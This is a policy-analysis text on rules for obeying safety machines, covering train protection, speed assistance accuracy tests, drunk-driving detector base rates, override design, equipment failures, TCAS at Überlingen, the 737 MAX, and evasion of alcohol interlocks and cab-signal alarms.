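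The study also found the dependence that the Pennsylvania Railroad's signal engineer had feared in 1925. Two crew members missed a temporary speed restriction because they were waiting for PTC to alert them, although they knew from their paperwork and briefing that PTC would be off on that stretch. NASA's analysts also noticed more reports in which the crew switched off a faulty system and the driver then forgot that the train's maximum speed was now lower.

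These interviews are good evidence that such errors happen, but they cannot show how often they happen, because everyone in the sample had already reported a problem, 47 of the 95 people who qualified did not return the call, and none of the largest freight railroads took part in the scheme.

Twenty-three of the 40 said they now drove more cautiously, mostly by braking earlier, so that the system would not stop them. This probably makes trains safer but less punctual. Trains also lose time when PTC intervenes for no reason. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, concluded that unnecessary stops and slowdowns can significantly disrupt a railroad's operations.

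For ISA, the main worry is that drivers will make up for lost speed by taking other risks. Early simulator work at Leeds gave this some support, as some drivers followed more closely. Samantha Jamson and colleagues later tested overtaking on a simulated country road. With binding ISA, drivers overtook less often, which is safer, but those who did pull out abandoned the manoeuvre more often, spent longer in the part of the road where the overtaking lane was ending, and cut back in more sharply. When drivers could override ISA, they switched it off for about 70% of overtakes and otherwise behaved much as usual. An Australian simulator study of systems that warned drivers about speeding or resisted it found little sign of harmful adaptation, even among inexperienced drivers.

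Nobody has estimated how many crashes these changes would cause. If slower traffic cuts fatal crashes by 15%, riskier driving would have to raise the remaining risk by about 18% to cancel the gain. The changes in overtaking that Jamson measured could hardly do that alone, because overtaking is a small part of most journeys. Closer following might, since it can last for a whole journey. The evidence for closer following comes mainly from drivers who could not override the system.

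## Setting the accuracy a machine needs before people must obey it

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can only slow drivers who leave it on, and they have little reason to do so if it keeps getting the limit wrong. EU law therefore requires a new car model to identify the right limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive before it can be approved. In June 2026 a British testing body measured three cars this way, and all scored above 90%. But at the places where the limit changed, the worst car was wrong about a quarter of the time.

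### What the EU test counts

The European Commission's test drive is normally 400 km long, on a route that the manufacturer, the testing laboratory and the approval authority agree beforehand. Town streets, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of it, and at least 15% must be driven in the dark. The system must identify the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. Stretches where the signs are faded, badly placed or overgrown do not count.

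In a separate test, the car must read at least three numbered signs that are missing from its map and show each limit within two seconds. Three signs is a very small sample, since a system that read only 75% of signs correctly would still get three in a row right about 42% of the time.

Measuring accuracy by distance favours long stretches with one limit. Suppose a car drives 30 km of motorway and then 5 km through a town where the limit changes every 500 metres. If it identifies the motorway limit correctly but gets two of the ten town limits wrong, it is right for 97% of the total distance and exactly 80% of the town distance, so it passes. But it was wrong at two of the 11 points where a new limit began, or 18%.

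The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2020), a draft from October of that year, also required a car to get the limit right at 90% of the signs it passed and allowed it to mistake something else for a speed sign no more than twice per 100 km. The final law contains neither condition.

The campaign group ETSC had wanted stricter accuracy requirements of 99% for signs that show a number and 95% for those that don't, such as the sign at the edge of a town. It expected cars to do worse on real roads than in the test, because the test leaves out bad signs. In its *Justification of the Changes to the draft Commission Delegated Act*, it also objected that the limit on false readings ignored map errors, arguing that drivers do not care whether a mistake came from the map or the camera.

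### What happens where the limit changes

Thatcham Research, which motor insurers fund, ran the British test. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham's staff drove the three cars a little over 4,500 miles in total. The last column of the table applies the results to a trip on which the speed limit changes 40 times.

| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, at changes | Errors in 40 changes |
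|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 10 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 7 |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | About 4 |

Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so these errors are not just slow readings. Most of them must have been short. If the 40 changes came in 100 km, the MG had the wrong limit for a total of 8.7 km, or less than 900 metres per error. Three cars are a small sample. Thatcham also drove them on British roads, so the results do not show how the cars would score on an EU test route.

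Even brief errors can greatly reduce drivers' trust. A driver who has just passed a sign can see at once that the display is wrong, whereas a correct display several kilometres later gives the driver no new information. The direction of the error also matters. If the system reads a 50 limit as 80, it gives no warning, and the driver may never notice. If it reads 80 as 50, it warns or resists a driver who is obeying the law. A driver who never speeds gets only false warnings, however accurate the system is, and so has the best reason to switch it off.

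The size of the error also matters. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW, the most accurate car overall, was out by much more when it was wrong. All three cars sometimes showed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 or 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) quotes the same engineer's suggestion that cars should filter out readings that are impossible in the country they are in. That looks easy to do, and it is important in cars whose cruise control follows the displayed limit, because they might brake hard for a 5 mph sign that isn't there.

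Drivers also switch these systems off for reasons other than inaccuracy. In a survey for *Is technology ruining new cars*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, 46% of drivers turned speed assistance off at least some of the time, and most of them said they felt they did not need it. Better cameras may not persuade these drivers to leave it on, although some may think they don't need it because most of the warnings they have heard were wrong.

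Thatcham's engineer wants at least 90% accuracy where the speed limit changes, and only the BMW among the three cars reached it. That may be enough for a system that any driver can switch off, but it would be far too low for one that drivers must obey, such as the speed limiters that Virginia courts can order for some dangerous drivers. A location error can make these limiters enforce the limit of a neighbouring road.

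### Why train protection can be firmer

Automatic train protection gets its limits from the railway, so it doesn't have to work them out from signs. The signalling equipment that decides whether a train may proceed also sends that decision to the train, and railway staff enter the speed limits for the track. In newer systems each message carries a check code, so the train's computer can reject one that arrives damaged. ISA has to read signs put up by road authorities, which have no such link with the car, and the European Commission only encourages governments to place signs correctly.

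The two systems also respond differently when information is missing. If a train under full supervision loses contact for too long, the computer applies the brakes. Railways can accept this because a stopped train is usually safe, unlike a car that stops in traffic. An ISA system that cannot determine the limit must show this to the driver, for instance with a question mark beside its best estimate, and it does not have to warn about speeding until it can determine the limit again.

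The equipment that American inspectors watched before the 1922 train control order wrongly indicated a clear line about once in 44,000 passages, while the best car in the Thatcham test was wrong at about one change in ten. The comparison is rough because the railway figure leaves out unnecessary stops, but no plausible number of those would close the gap.

Defaulting to the brakes works only if the equipment registers a fault as danger. At Ripley in 1957, a damp coil failed in a way that the equipment registered as a green signal. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System has a similar weakness. Its loops are live only when the signal is red, so a dead loop would let a train through. The railway therefore monitors the loops and alerts the signaller when one fails.

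### A drink-driving detector in every new car

Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law goes further than ISA because it calls for a machine that can stop an ordinary motorist from driving. It directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new passenger vehicles that prevents impaired driving. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08%, or both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car, such as blowing into a tube. When it detects an impaired driver, it must "prevent or limit" the vehicle's operation. The law requires the technology to be accurate but does not say how accurate.

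The rule was due in November 2024, and the law allows up to three more years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off its funding, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). A month later, NHTSA told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that the technology was not ready. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol is at or above 0.08%. Several states have test cars with breath sensors, but the driver has to breathe directly at them. Most driver-monitoring cameras look for drowsiness and inattention. The error rate of existing detectors around the legal limit is "unacceptably high".

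MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the technology to detect drunk drivers already exists, and NHTSA did find promising prototypes. But the agency has to write a test that lets manufacturers know in advance whether a car will pass, and it is still developing the equipment, including a device that imitates a drunk person's breath. It also seems to be in no hurry with simpler technology. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), it proposed in November to give manufacturers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its standard for automatic emergency braking. Its administrator said that the technology had progressed less than expected.

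### Why most blocks would be mistakes

Suppose drivers start their cars a million times, 2,000 of those starts are by people over the limit, and a sensor judges drunk and sober drivers correctly 99% of the time. The sensor correctly blocks 1,980 starts by drunk drivers and wrongly blocks 9,980 of the 998,000 starts by sober ones, so only about one block in six is correct.

When what a test looks for is rare, even a small error rate among everybody else can produce more false alarms than true ones. This is called the base-rate problem. If a share *p* of drivers are drunk, and the sensor correctly identifies a share *s* of drunk drivers and a share *c* of sober ones, the share of blocked drivers who are drunk is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

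The share of drunk drivers may be lower than in this example. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, or about 560 episodes per million trips. People probably under-report drunk driving, though. The share should be much higher among convicted drink-drivers, so the table also shows a group in which people over the limit make 20,000 of every million starts.

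| Per million starts | NHTSA's figures | First example | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers over the limit | 560 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct blocks | 554 | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| Drunk drivers missed | 6 | 20 | 200 |
| False blocks | 9,994 | 9,980 | 9,800 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 5% | 17% | 67% |

The same interlock sensor is usually wrong when it blocks an ordinary driver but usually right when it blocks someone from the high-risk group, which is a strong argument for requiring interlocks only for convicted drivers.

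Convicted drivers probably try to drive drunk less often once they have an interlock, because they know it will stop them. Interlocks blocked more than 336,000 such attempts in 2025, according to *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026). If 350,000 cars had the device and each started three times a day, that would be about one start in 1,100. Interlocks must therefore be far more accurate than 99% or have some way of correcting their mistakes, because otherwise most of their blocks would be false.

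Testing again can reduce wrongful blocks. If the sensor in the first example blocked a car only after two positive tests, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly block about 100 sober drivers instead of 9,980 and still catch 1,960 of the 2,000 drunk ones. About 95% of its blocks would then be correct. But the cause of an error often lasts from one test to the next. Mouthwash and some foods leave alcohol in the mouth, which makes the breath reading too high, and a second test a few seconds later would also read too high. This alcohol is gone within about 15 minutes, so interlocks let the driver wait and try again. A passive sensor that reads a passenger's breath as the driver's would keep doing so while the passenger was in the car.

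Interlock sensors also drift with age, so technicians recalibrate them at regular service visits using a gas with a known amount of alcohol. Section 24220 would put sensors in millions of cars whose owners are under no court order to bring them in for service, so those sensors would have to stay accurate for years without recalibration.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which drivers the sensor gets wrong. Suppose its readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. A driver at a legal 0.07% would read 0.08% or more about 16% of the time, while one at 0.03% almost never would. Blocking only at 0.10% would nearly eliminate the false blocks at 0.07%, but a driver at 0.09% would get through 84% of the time. Interlocks avoid most of this problem by blocking at around 0.02%, but a detector for all drivers could not use that threshold, because most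 Americans may legally drive after a drink or two.

NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be. It wrote that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year. At that accuracy, its trip count would imply about 227 million errors a year once every car had a sensor, or nearly one for each licensed driver. NHTSA's lower range therefore fits the earlier years of a mandate, when most cars would still lack a sensor.

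The mandate could still be a good idea with that many errors. NHTSA puts the cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion a year. If the sensors prevented all of those deaths, 227 million false blocks would cancel the benefit only if they cost more than about $730 each on average. At 99% accuracy, with ten times as many false blocks, the break-even cost would fall to about $73. This leaves out the price of the sensors and the injuries they would prevent, and it generously assumes that no blocked drunk driver finds another car. A five-minute wait for a second test costs most people far less than $73, but a missed shift can cost more. The accuracy a rule needs therefore depends heavily on what happens to a sober driver after the block. The law's wording leaves room for a car that "limits" a suspected drunk driver to a low speed, which does less harm when it is wrong than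 a car that refuses to start.

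## Writing rules for overrides, breakdowns and conflicting orders

An alcohol interlock can block a sober driver by mistake, and a speed limiter that works perfectly can still keep a trucker from accelerating out of danger. A rule that makes people defer to a machine has to specify what happens in these cases, when the machine breaks down, and when the machine and a person in authority give opposite orders.

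### When the machine works but obeying it is dangerous

Gene Michaud, a trucker in Ontario, drove with his limiter set to 109.4 km/h, although the province allows no more than 105. Police charged him, and he argued that the law endangered him and so deprived him of "security of the person", which section 7 of Canada's Charter of Rights protects. *Canadian Court Lets Stand 65 MPH Speed-Limiter Rule*, from Transport Topics, lists the dangers he cited: being unable to match the traffic at ramps, taking too long to pass slower vehicles, and being unable to accelerate out of a jack-knife, in which the trailer swings round towards the cab.

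York University's *A Reluctant Justification* (2015) follows the case through three courts. The justice of the peace acquitted Michaud because nobody had shown that limiters made roads safer. On appeal, the prosecution introduced a 2012 American study of 20 truck fleets, which led the judge to reverse the acquittal. The law had taken effect in 2009, three years before the study appeared.

Ontario's Court of Appeal decided the case in August 2015. It had to apply a test from the Supreme Court's 2013 *Bedford* decision, under which a court first considers only the effect on the person complaining and ignores the benefit to everyone else. The evidence suggested that drivers accelerate to avoid a crash in about 2% of traffic conflicts. A speed limiter makes the road more dangerous for drivers in those conflicts, so Justice Lauwers found, "most reluctantly", that it infringed Michaud's rights.

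The government could still justify the infringement under section 1 of the Charter, where the public benefit counts. Lauwers accepted that the law had an important aim and that limiters served it. Michaud said police with radar guns could achieve the same aim, but Lauwers thought courts should leave such choices to legislators. Any number in a safety standard is arbitrary in the ordinary sense, and 105 km/h was a reasonable choice on roads with a limit of 100. He weighed the 2% against the crashes that slower trucks avoid or make less severe, and upheld the law. No Canadian court had justified a section 7 infringement this way before. In May 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada (2016) declined to hear a further appeal.

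The legal blog Double Aspect's *Safety, First* (2015) doubted that Michaud had shown any danger, because drivers who accelerated out of trouble may have had other ways out and nobody knew how fast they were going. The physics supports this doubt. A 36-tonne truck with a 350 kW engine has little spare power at 105 km/h and can accelerate at only about 0.15 m/s². After five seconds it would be about two metres ahead of where the limiter would have left it. If the driver instead braked at 4 m/s², it would be 50 metres behind. The limiter also does not restrict the engine below 105 km/h, which covers most merging and most jack-knifes, since jack-knifes usually start under braking. The complaint about slow passing remains valid.

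Michaud also said that slow trucks were a hazard. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) checked one version of this claim and found that the share of trucks struck from behind hardly changed, from 10.0% before the law to 10.5% after it. It also found that collisions blamed on speeding truckers fell 73%, but the comparable figure for other drivers fell 30%, so limiters probably explain only part of the drop.

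### Kinds of override

Ontario gave truckers a margin of 5 km/h but no override. Where legislators allow an override, they can limit how long it lasts, record its use, or make the operator ask someone else first.

A time-limited override, like the button in New York's municipal vehicles, suits sudden danger, which is usually over in seconds. Virginia's court-ordered limiters also have an override. In a loaded truck, ten extra seconds of full power would add only about 5 km/h, so drivers would seldom avoid a crash with it and would mostly use it to overtake. Faster overtaking may be a good reason to provide an override, since two limited trucks can block a motorway for a long time, but it differs from Michaud's reason.

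A logged override leaves the decision with the operator, who may have to explain it later. It works when somebody with power over the operator, such as an employer or a court, reads the log. Private motorists have nobody in that role. Logs also show how often people need the override. Ontario's court had to infer this from a study of traffic conflicts, and a year of logs from a few hundred trucks would have been better evidence.

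On British railways, a driver needs the signaller's permission to pass a red signal. This works because the train has stopped and the signaller knows which other trains are nearby, while the driver doesn't. A trucker with two seconds to act would have no time to ask permission. Requiring approval from a second person who has no independent information, or who always agrees, adds delay but little safety.

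Drafters can combine the three. For example, a rule could let an operator override the machine immediately for a short time, require a record of the override, and require someone else's consent to continue it.

### When the machine is out of service

According to a Ministry of Transport report on an accident at Portsmouth, from April 1978 British Rail did not allow trains with its warning system, AWS, to enter service with the equipment isolated, except for some on the Southern Region. Staff there later sealed the isolating cock in the working position. A rule about entering service still leaves open what to do when the equipment fails during the day.

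On 19 September 1997 an express from Swansea to London ran past a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people. Staff had switched off the faulty AWS in the leading cab, so the driver heard no horn at the two caution signals before the red one. The train and the line also had full automatic train protection, as part of British Rail's trial, but it was not in use either. In practice, a train whose AWS failed could stay in traffic at full speed with one driver. Turning the train so that the other cab led, or adding a second driver, would have made up for much of the lost protection.

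After years of relying on the horn, the driver was in the position Rudd had warned about in 1925. The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed* reports that the public inquiry put the driver's "unexplained inattention" first among the causes but ranked the failures of the train operator and the track owner "equally in their potency".

On 24 July 2013, an express from Madrid took a curve at Santiago de Compostela in Spain at about 179 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h, and some 80 people died. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor and had lost track of where he was. *Analysing the root causes of Spain's high speed derailment*, in Rail Technology Magazine, reports that the train's European Train Control System (ETCS) had been off since 2012. Renfe, the operator, had cited operating problems, and Adif, which runs the tracks, had agreed to let it run without the system.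 The older system still in use did not check the train's speed on the approach to the curve.

How much this mattered is disputed, because the ETCS equipment on the track ended a few kilometres before the curve. Working ETCS on the train would not have supervised the curve, though it might have alerted the driver where its coverage ended. According to Railway Technology, a 2015 study for the judicial investigation called the missing ETCS a major contributing factor. A year later the EU's rail agency questioned the independence of the Spanish commission that had written the official report. Soon after the crash, Adif fitted beacons that brake a train approaching that curve too fast. The beacons were cheap, and Adif could have installed them when it agreed to let the trains run without ETCS.

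The courts took over ten years to assign blame. In July 2024 a judge sentenced both the driver and Adif's former head of operating safety to 30 months in prison, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024). An appeal court later acquitted the safety head of criminal liability, as Bustos explains in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (2026). Only the driver, who had not decided to switch ETCS off, was left criminally liable.

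American rules address the question Southall raised by limiting a train's speed according to the protection it still has. The eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, as of July 2026, sets these speed limits for a train whose positive train control (PTC) fails after departure.

| Protection still working | Train | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in the cab, with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |
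| Signals beside the track | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Signals beside the track | Freight | 49 mph |
| Signals beside the track | Freight with toxic-by-inhalation cargo | 40 mph |
| No signals | Any without such cargo | 40 mph |
| No signals | Any with such cargo | 30 mph |

The crew must report the failure as soon as it is safe, and a train with faulty onboard equipment may go no farther than the next place that can repair or exchange it. These caps would have limited the Southall train to 59 mph on a line where expresses ran at 125, and cut the crash energy by more than three quarters. But the caps depend on the crew remembering them, and NASA's analysts found that some drivers forgot.

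A train whose PTC won't start before departure generally may not leave. In 2023 this happened to about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, and eight wider outages each stopped several trains at once. Until the end of 2022, an exception let such trains run under speed limits, potentially indefinitely. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed a narrower exception for failures that affect many trains. Those trains could run under the caps above for 24 hours and then only at restricted speed, at most 20 mph.

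Unions feared that any exception would delay repairs. The second stage addresses much of this concern, because a 40-mile commuter trip takes two hours at 20 mph and passengers would soon complain. The time allowed in the first stage seems generous, since two of the commuter railroads the agency consulted had fixed their recent outages in about two hours.

The July 2026 text does not contain the new exception, so the agency still has to handle such failures case by case. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate* records that when PTC servers failed in Florida on 5 December 2025, two railroads asked for permission to keep running and got it the same day, with restrictions.

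For planned shutdowns, the 2024 proposal would require a railroad to show that the outage is as short as possible and to explain what will prevent each of the four kinds of accident PTC is meant to stop. One of the four is derailment from excessive speed, so a request like Renfe's could not have succeeded under the proposal without an explanation of what would keep trains from taking the curve too fast.

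Falling back on restricted speed has its own weakness, because the crew must judge how fast is safe. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews apparently got this wrong. Three happened at only 12 or 13 mph. The agency found that some crews assumed any speed that positive train control allowed was safe.

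### When the machine and a person disagree

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first gives a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

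On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, Germany. At 21:34:42 both crews got a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend quickly. He was working alone, with two screens to watch and his main phone line out of service. At 21:34:56 the Tupolev's TCAS issued "climb" and the 757's issued "descend". According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the 757's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his order and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people aboard died.

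The controller's plan would have worked if the 757 had stayed level, because the Tupolev had come down about 1,100 feet by then. Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it.

| | 757 follows TCAS and descends | 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Safe | Safe |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | Safe |

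A rule that crews must obey the controller over TCAS would not have prevented the collision. The 757's crew had no order from the controller, so they would still have followed TCAS, and the controller did not know about their TCAS instruction to descend. "Always follow the resolution advisory" works because each crew can apply it without knowing what the other has heard.

*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) notes that American rules already required this, but that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets world standards, had not addressed it. Seventeen months earlier, a nearly identical conflict had brought two Japanese airliners with 677 people aboard within 35 feet of each other. The German investigators criticised the ambiguity of ICAO's rules, although FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision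 avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss air traffic service received the most blame.

According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen* account, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

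### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that automatically moved a tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

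On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. By then pilots knew about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut it off, but these also cut power to the electric motor they needed to raise the nose, and at that speed they could not turn the manual wheel far enough. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

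An override existed and had worked on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, when a third pilot in the cockpit helped a different crew find it. But pilots first had to diagnose the fault amid several other alarms, and Boeing had assumed they would react within about four seconds.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. Suppose one sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flights. At 1,200 flights a day, roughly the MAX fleet's rate before regulators grounded it, a single-sensor design would act on a false reading about every twelve weeks. Two independent sensors would both fail on the same flight once in ten billion flights. Ice or a maintenance error could affect both, so the true risk is higher, but still far lower than with one sensor. The new version also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with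 the control column.

### When "obey the machine" was the right rule

The strongest reason to obey TCAS is that two crews must make opposite moves within seconds and cannot consult each other. This would hold even if a good controller chose slightly better manoeuvres, because the crews are safer following one mediocre plan than two good plans that conflict. MCAS did not coordinate aircraft with each other, so Boeing could not use this argument to defend MCAS's authority.

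TCAS also had better information than the controller it overruled. It measured the other aircraft's position about once a second, while his radar refreshed more slowly and did not show him the advisories. On the MAX, the pilots had the better information, since they could see the horizon and compare the captain's instruments with the copilot's.

The harm caused by a machine's mistakes also matters. A needless TCAS resolution advisory usually changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet and causes some alarm in the cabin, and it is over within a minute. A mistaken MCAS activation made the next one more dangerous. A lorry limiter is closer to TCAS in this respect, because a loaded lorry that obeys it when it would be better to accelerate loses about two metres.

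A pilot can disobey TCAS by not following its instruction, and the rule allows this when obeying would endanger the aircraft. For example, a stall or terrain warning takes priority. The MAX crews, by contrast, had to find the right switches to disable the automation while the aircraft was diving.

Some pilots will still disobey when they shouldn't, and TCAS now handles this better than it did in 2002. The version in use at Überlingen could reverse an advisory if the other aircraft moved the wrong way, but not when both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height. Engineers corrected this in version 7.1, which European airliners have had to carry since December 2015.

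## Dealing with evasion and tampering

A pilot decides within seconds whether to ignore a collision warning, but drivers and train crews usually have longer to evade a safeguard. They do so by never installing the device, using a vehicle without one, defeating it, or switching it off where the law allows. For alcohol interlocks, never installing the device is probably by far the most common method.

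### Never installing an interlock

*Evaluation of State Ignition Interlock Programs* (Casanova-Powell, Hedlund and colleagues, 2015) compares about 300,000 interlocks in use in 2013 with 1.4 million drink-driving arrests a year, a ratio of 21%. A more recent NHTSA summary gives roughly 336,000 installations and 1 million arrests a year, or 34%. Most of that increase comes from the fall in arrests, since with 1.4 million arrests the newer figure would be 24%.

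Neither ratio measures how many people obey an order to install an interlock, because some arrests never lead to an order. Washington State has better data. JLARC, the state legislature's audit committee, found that about 45% of drivers earning $20,000 to $30,000 installed a required interlock, against about 69% of those earning $90,000 to $100,000. The median wage of people under the requirement is $28,000, so the lower figure is closer to the typical case. The Spokesman-Review reported in April 2026 that the police sergeant who runs the state's programme told legislators that Washington is among the leading states for compliance, but that it is "still not great".

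The device costs about $2,700 a year in Washington, which is well over twice the often-quoted three dollars a day and nearly a tenth of that median wage before tax. If the lower-paid group installed interlocks as often as the better-paid group, its installations would rise by about half. That is probably the most a subsidy could achieve, because better-paid people are also more likely to own a car and to need a licence for work.

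States have raised installation mainly by changing the rules. IIHS studied three changes in Washington. Requiring interlocks for first offenders raised the installation rate by 6%. Requiring them during the suspension before a conviction added 3%, and having the licensing department issue the orders instead of the courts added another 3%. These gains were modest, and after the first change, more first offenders got their charges reduced to reckless or negligent driving, which didn't require an interlock. Requiring interlocks for those lesser charges too would remedy this.

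Until 2011 a convicted driver in Washington state could also wait out the interlock period with a suspended licence. The state then made a period with an interlock a condition of getting the licence back, according to Automotive Fleet. Waiting now only postpones the interlock, though the rule doesn't affect someone willing to drive without a licence indefinitely. AAA counted only 13 states with such a rule in 2026, plus Washington, D.C. Other states instead reward offenders who install an interlock by shortening the period in which they may not drive at all.

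Between 2006 and 2011, the number of interlocks in use rose from 2,755 to 17,461 in Colorado but only from 1,612 to 2,308 in Georgia. Offenders in the two states are unlikely to differ that much, so the law and its administration probably explain most of the gap. Casanova-Powell and colleagues listed eight features they expected to matter, several of which concern follow-up, such as checking that people ordered to install an interlock do so, and penalising them quickly if they drive without one.

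### Using another car or defeating the device

An interlock works only on the car it is fitted to, so an offender can evade it by driving another. Washington requires offenders to have one on any vehicle they operate, but a relative's car usually has none, and the police have to stop the driver to find out. Several older studies cited by CrimeSolutions found that more than half of drink-drivers with suspended licences kept driving. Anne McCartt of IIHS, quoted in Automotive Fleet, thought that offenders find it easier to drive while suspended than to get past an interlock.

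An interlock's data log gives some protection against evasion. A person who drives to work five days a week should start the car at least 40 times a month. If the log records only eight starts, the person is probably driving another vehicle, though they may be taking the bus.

This matters for compliance-based removal, under which offenders who break the programme's rules must keep the interlock for longer. GHSA (2023), the association of state road safety offices, counted 33 states and the District of Columbia with such laws. If the law counts only failed tests and signs of tampering, an offender who parks the interlocked car for six months and drives a borrowed one has a perfect record. A rule could avoid this by requiring a minimum amount of driving, with an exception for people who can show they rarely drive.

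Drivers defeat an installed interlock by having somebody else give the breath sample, starting the engine without a sample, or interfering with the equipment. Retests every 20 to 30 minutes catch drivers whose friend gave only the first sample. A technician inspects the installation every 30 to 60 days for signs of bypass. Many programmes also require a camera that photographs whoever gives the sample.

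Supervisors should treat different kinds of log entry differently. A failed test means that the interlock worked, and a failure early in the morning often comes from the previous night's drinking. A missed retest is ambiguous, because the driver may have been avoiding the test or may have parked and walked away. Loss of power is more suspicious, unless the car has just been in a repair garage. Somebody has to read the log to tell these apart, and NHTSA warns that limited funds may restrict states' ability to monitor offenders and prevent tampering. According to the Washington State Patrol's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance Report* (2025), the state legislature ordered the agency in 2024 to raise compliance and to account for its staffing and results.

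### The taped whistle at Chase

On 4 January 1987, three coupled locomotives of the freight railroad Conrail ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at at least 120 mph. The Amtrak driver and 15 passengers died.

The locomotives had cab signals and a whistle that sounded when the signal became more restrictive. The driver silenced it by pressing and releasing a pedal. If he didn't, it kept sounding, but the train did not brake automatically. According to NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988), investigators found the whistle wrapped tightly in duct tape and could not hear it over another locomotive's idling engine. Somebody had also disabled the deadman pedal, which brakes the train if the driver's foot comes off it.

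The NTSB could not establish who had taped the whistle, or when, though people often say the crew silenced their own alarm. It concluded that the crew had not tested the equipment properly before leaving, and a proper test would have revealed the tape. The last documented test of that locomotive's cab signals was 19 days old. Federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight more taped whistles on Conrail locomotives afterwards. That is under 1% of Conrail's roughly 1,300 locomotives of this kind, but the inspectors are unlikely to have checked them all.

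Whoever applied the tape was probably trying to avoid the noise. The whistle produced 95 to 105 decibels, which the NTSB acknowledged could be irritating. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the freight driver's impairment from marijuana. Still, the whistle should have sounded about 3.1 km before the stop signal and again at 1.4 km. The driver braked at 64 mph with only about 600 metres left. He could have stopped in well under 1.5 km, so a warning he noticed would probably have been enough to prevent the crash.

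Besides tolerating poor testing, Conrail had by 1981 replaced its locomotives that had automatic train control with others that had only the warning whistle. In 1979 two people had died in a collision in Wyoming after a Union Pacific brakeman muted the same kind of alarm with a rag. Union Pacific then accepted the NTSB's advice to add automatic braking. Conrail began to do so only after the collision at Chase, and had converted 841 of its 1,583 road locomotives by December 1987. The new equipment included an electronic alarm meant to reduce both the motive and the opportunity for tampering by being less irritating and harder to silence.

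In June 1988, Congress told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to prohibit tampering with safety devices and made individuals liable as well as railroads. FRA's *Statement of Agency Enforcement Policy on Tampering* covers deadman controls, cab signal whistles and, since later amendments, positive train control equipment. It excludes ordinary radios and cab fans, partly because there was no history of people tampering with them.

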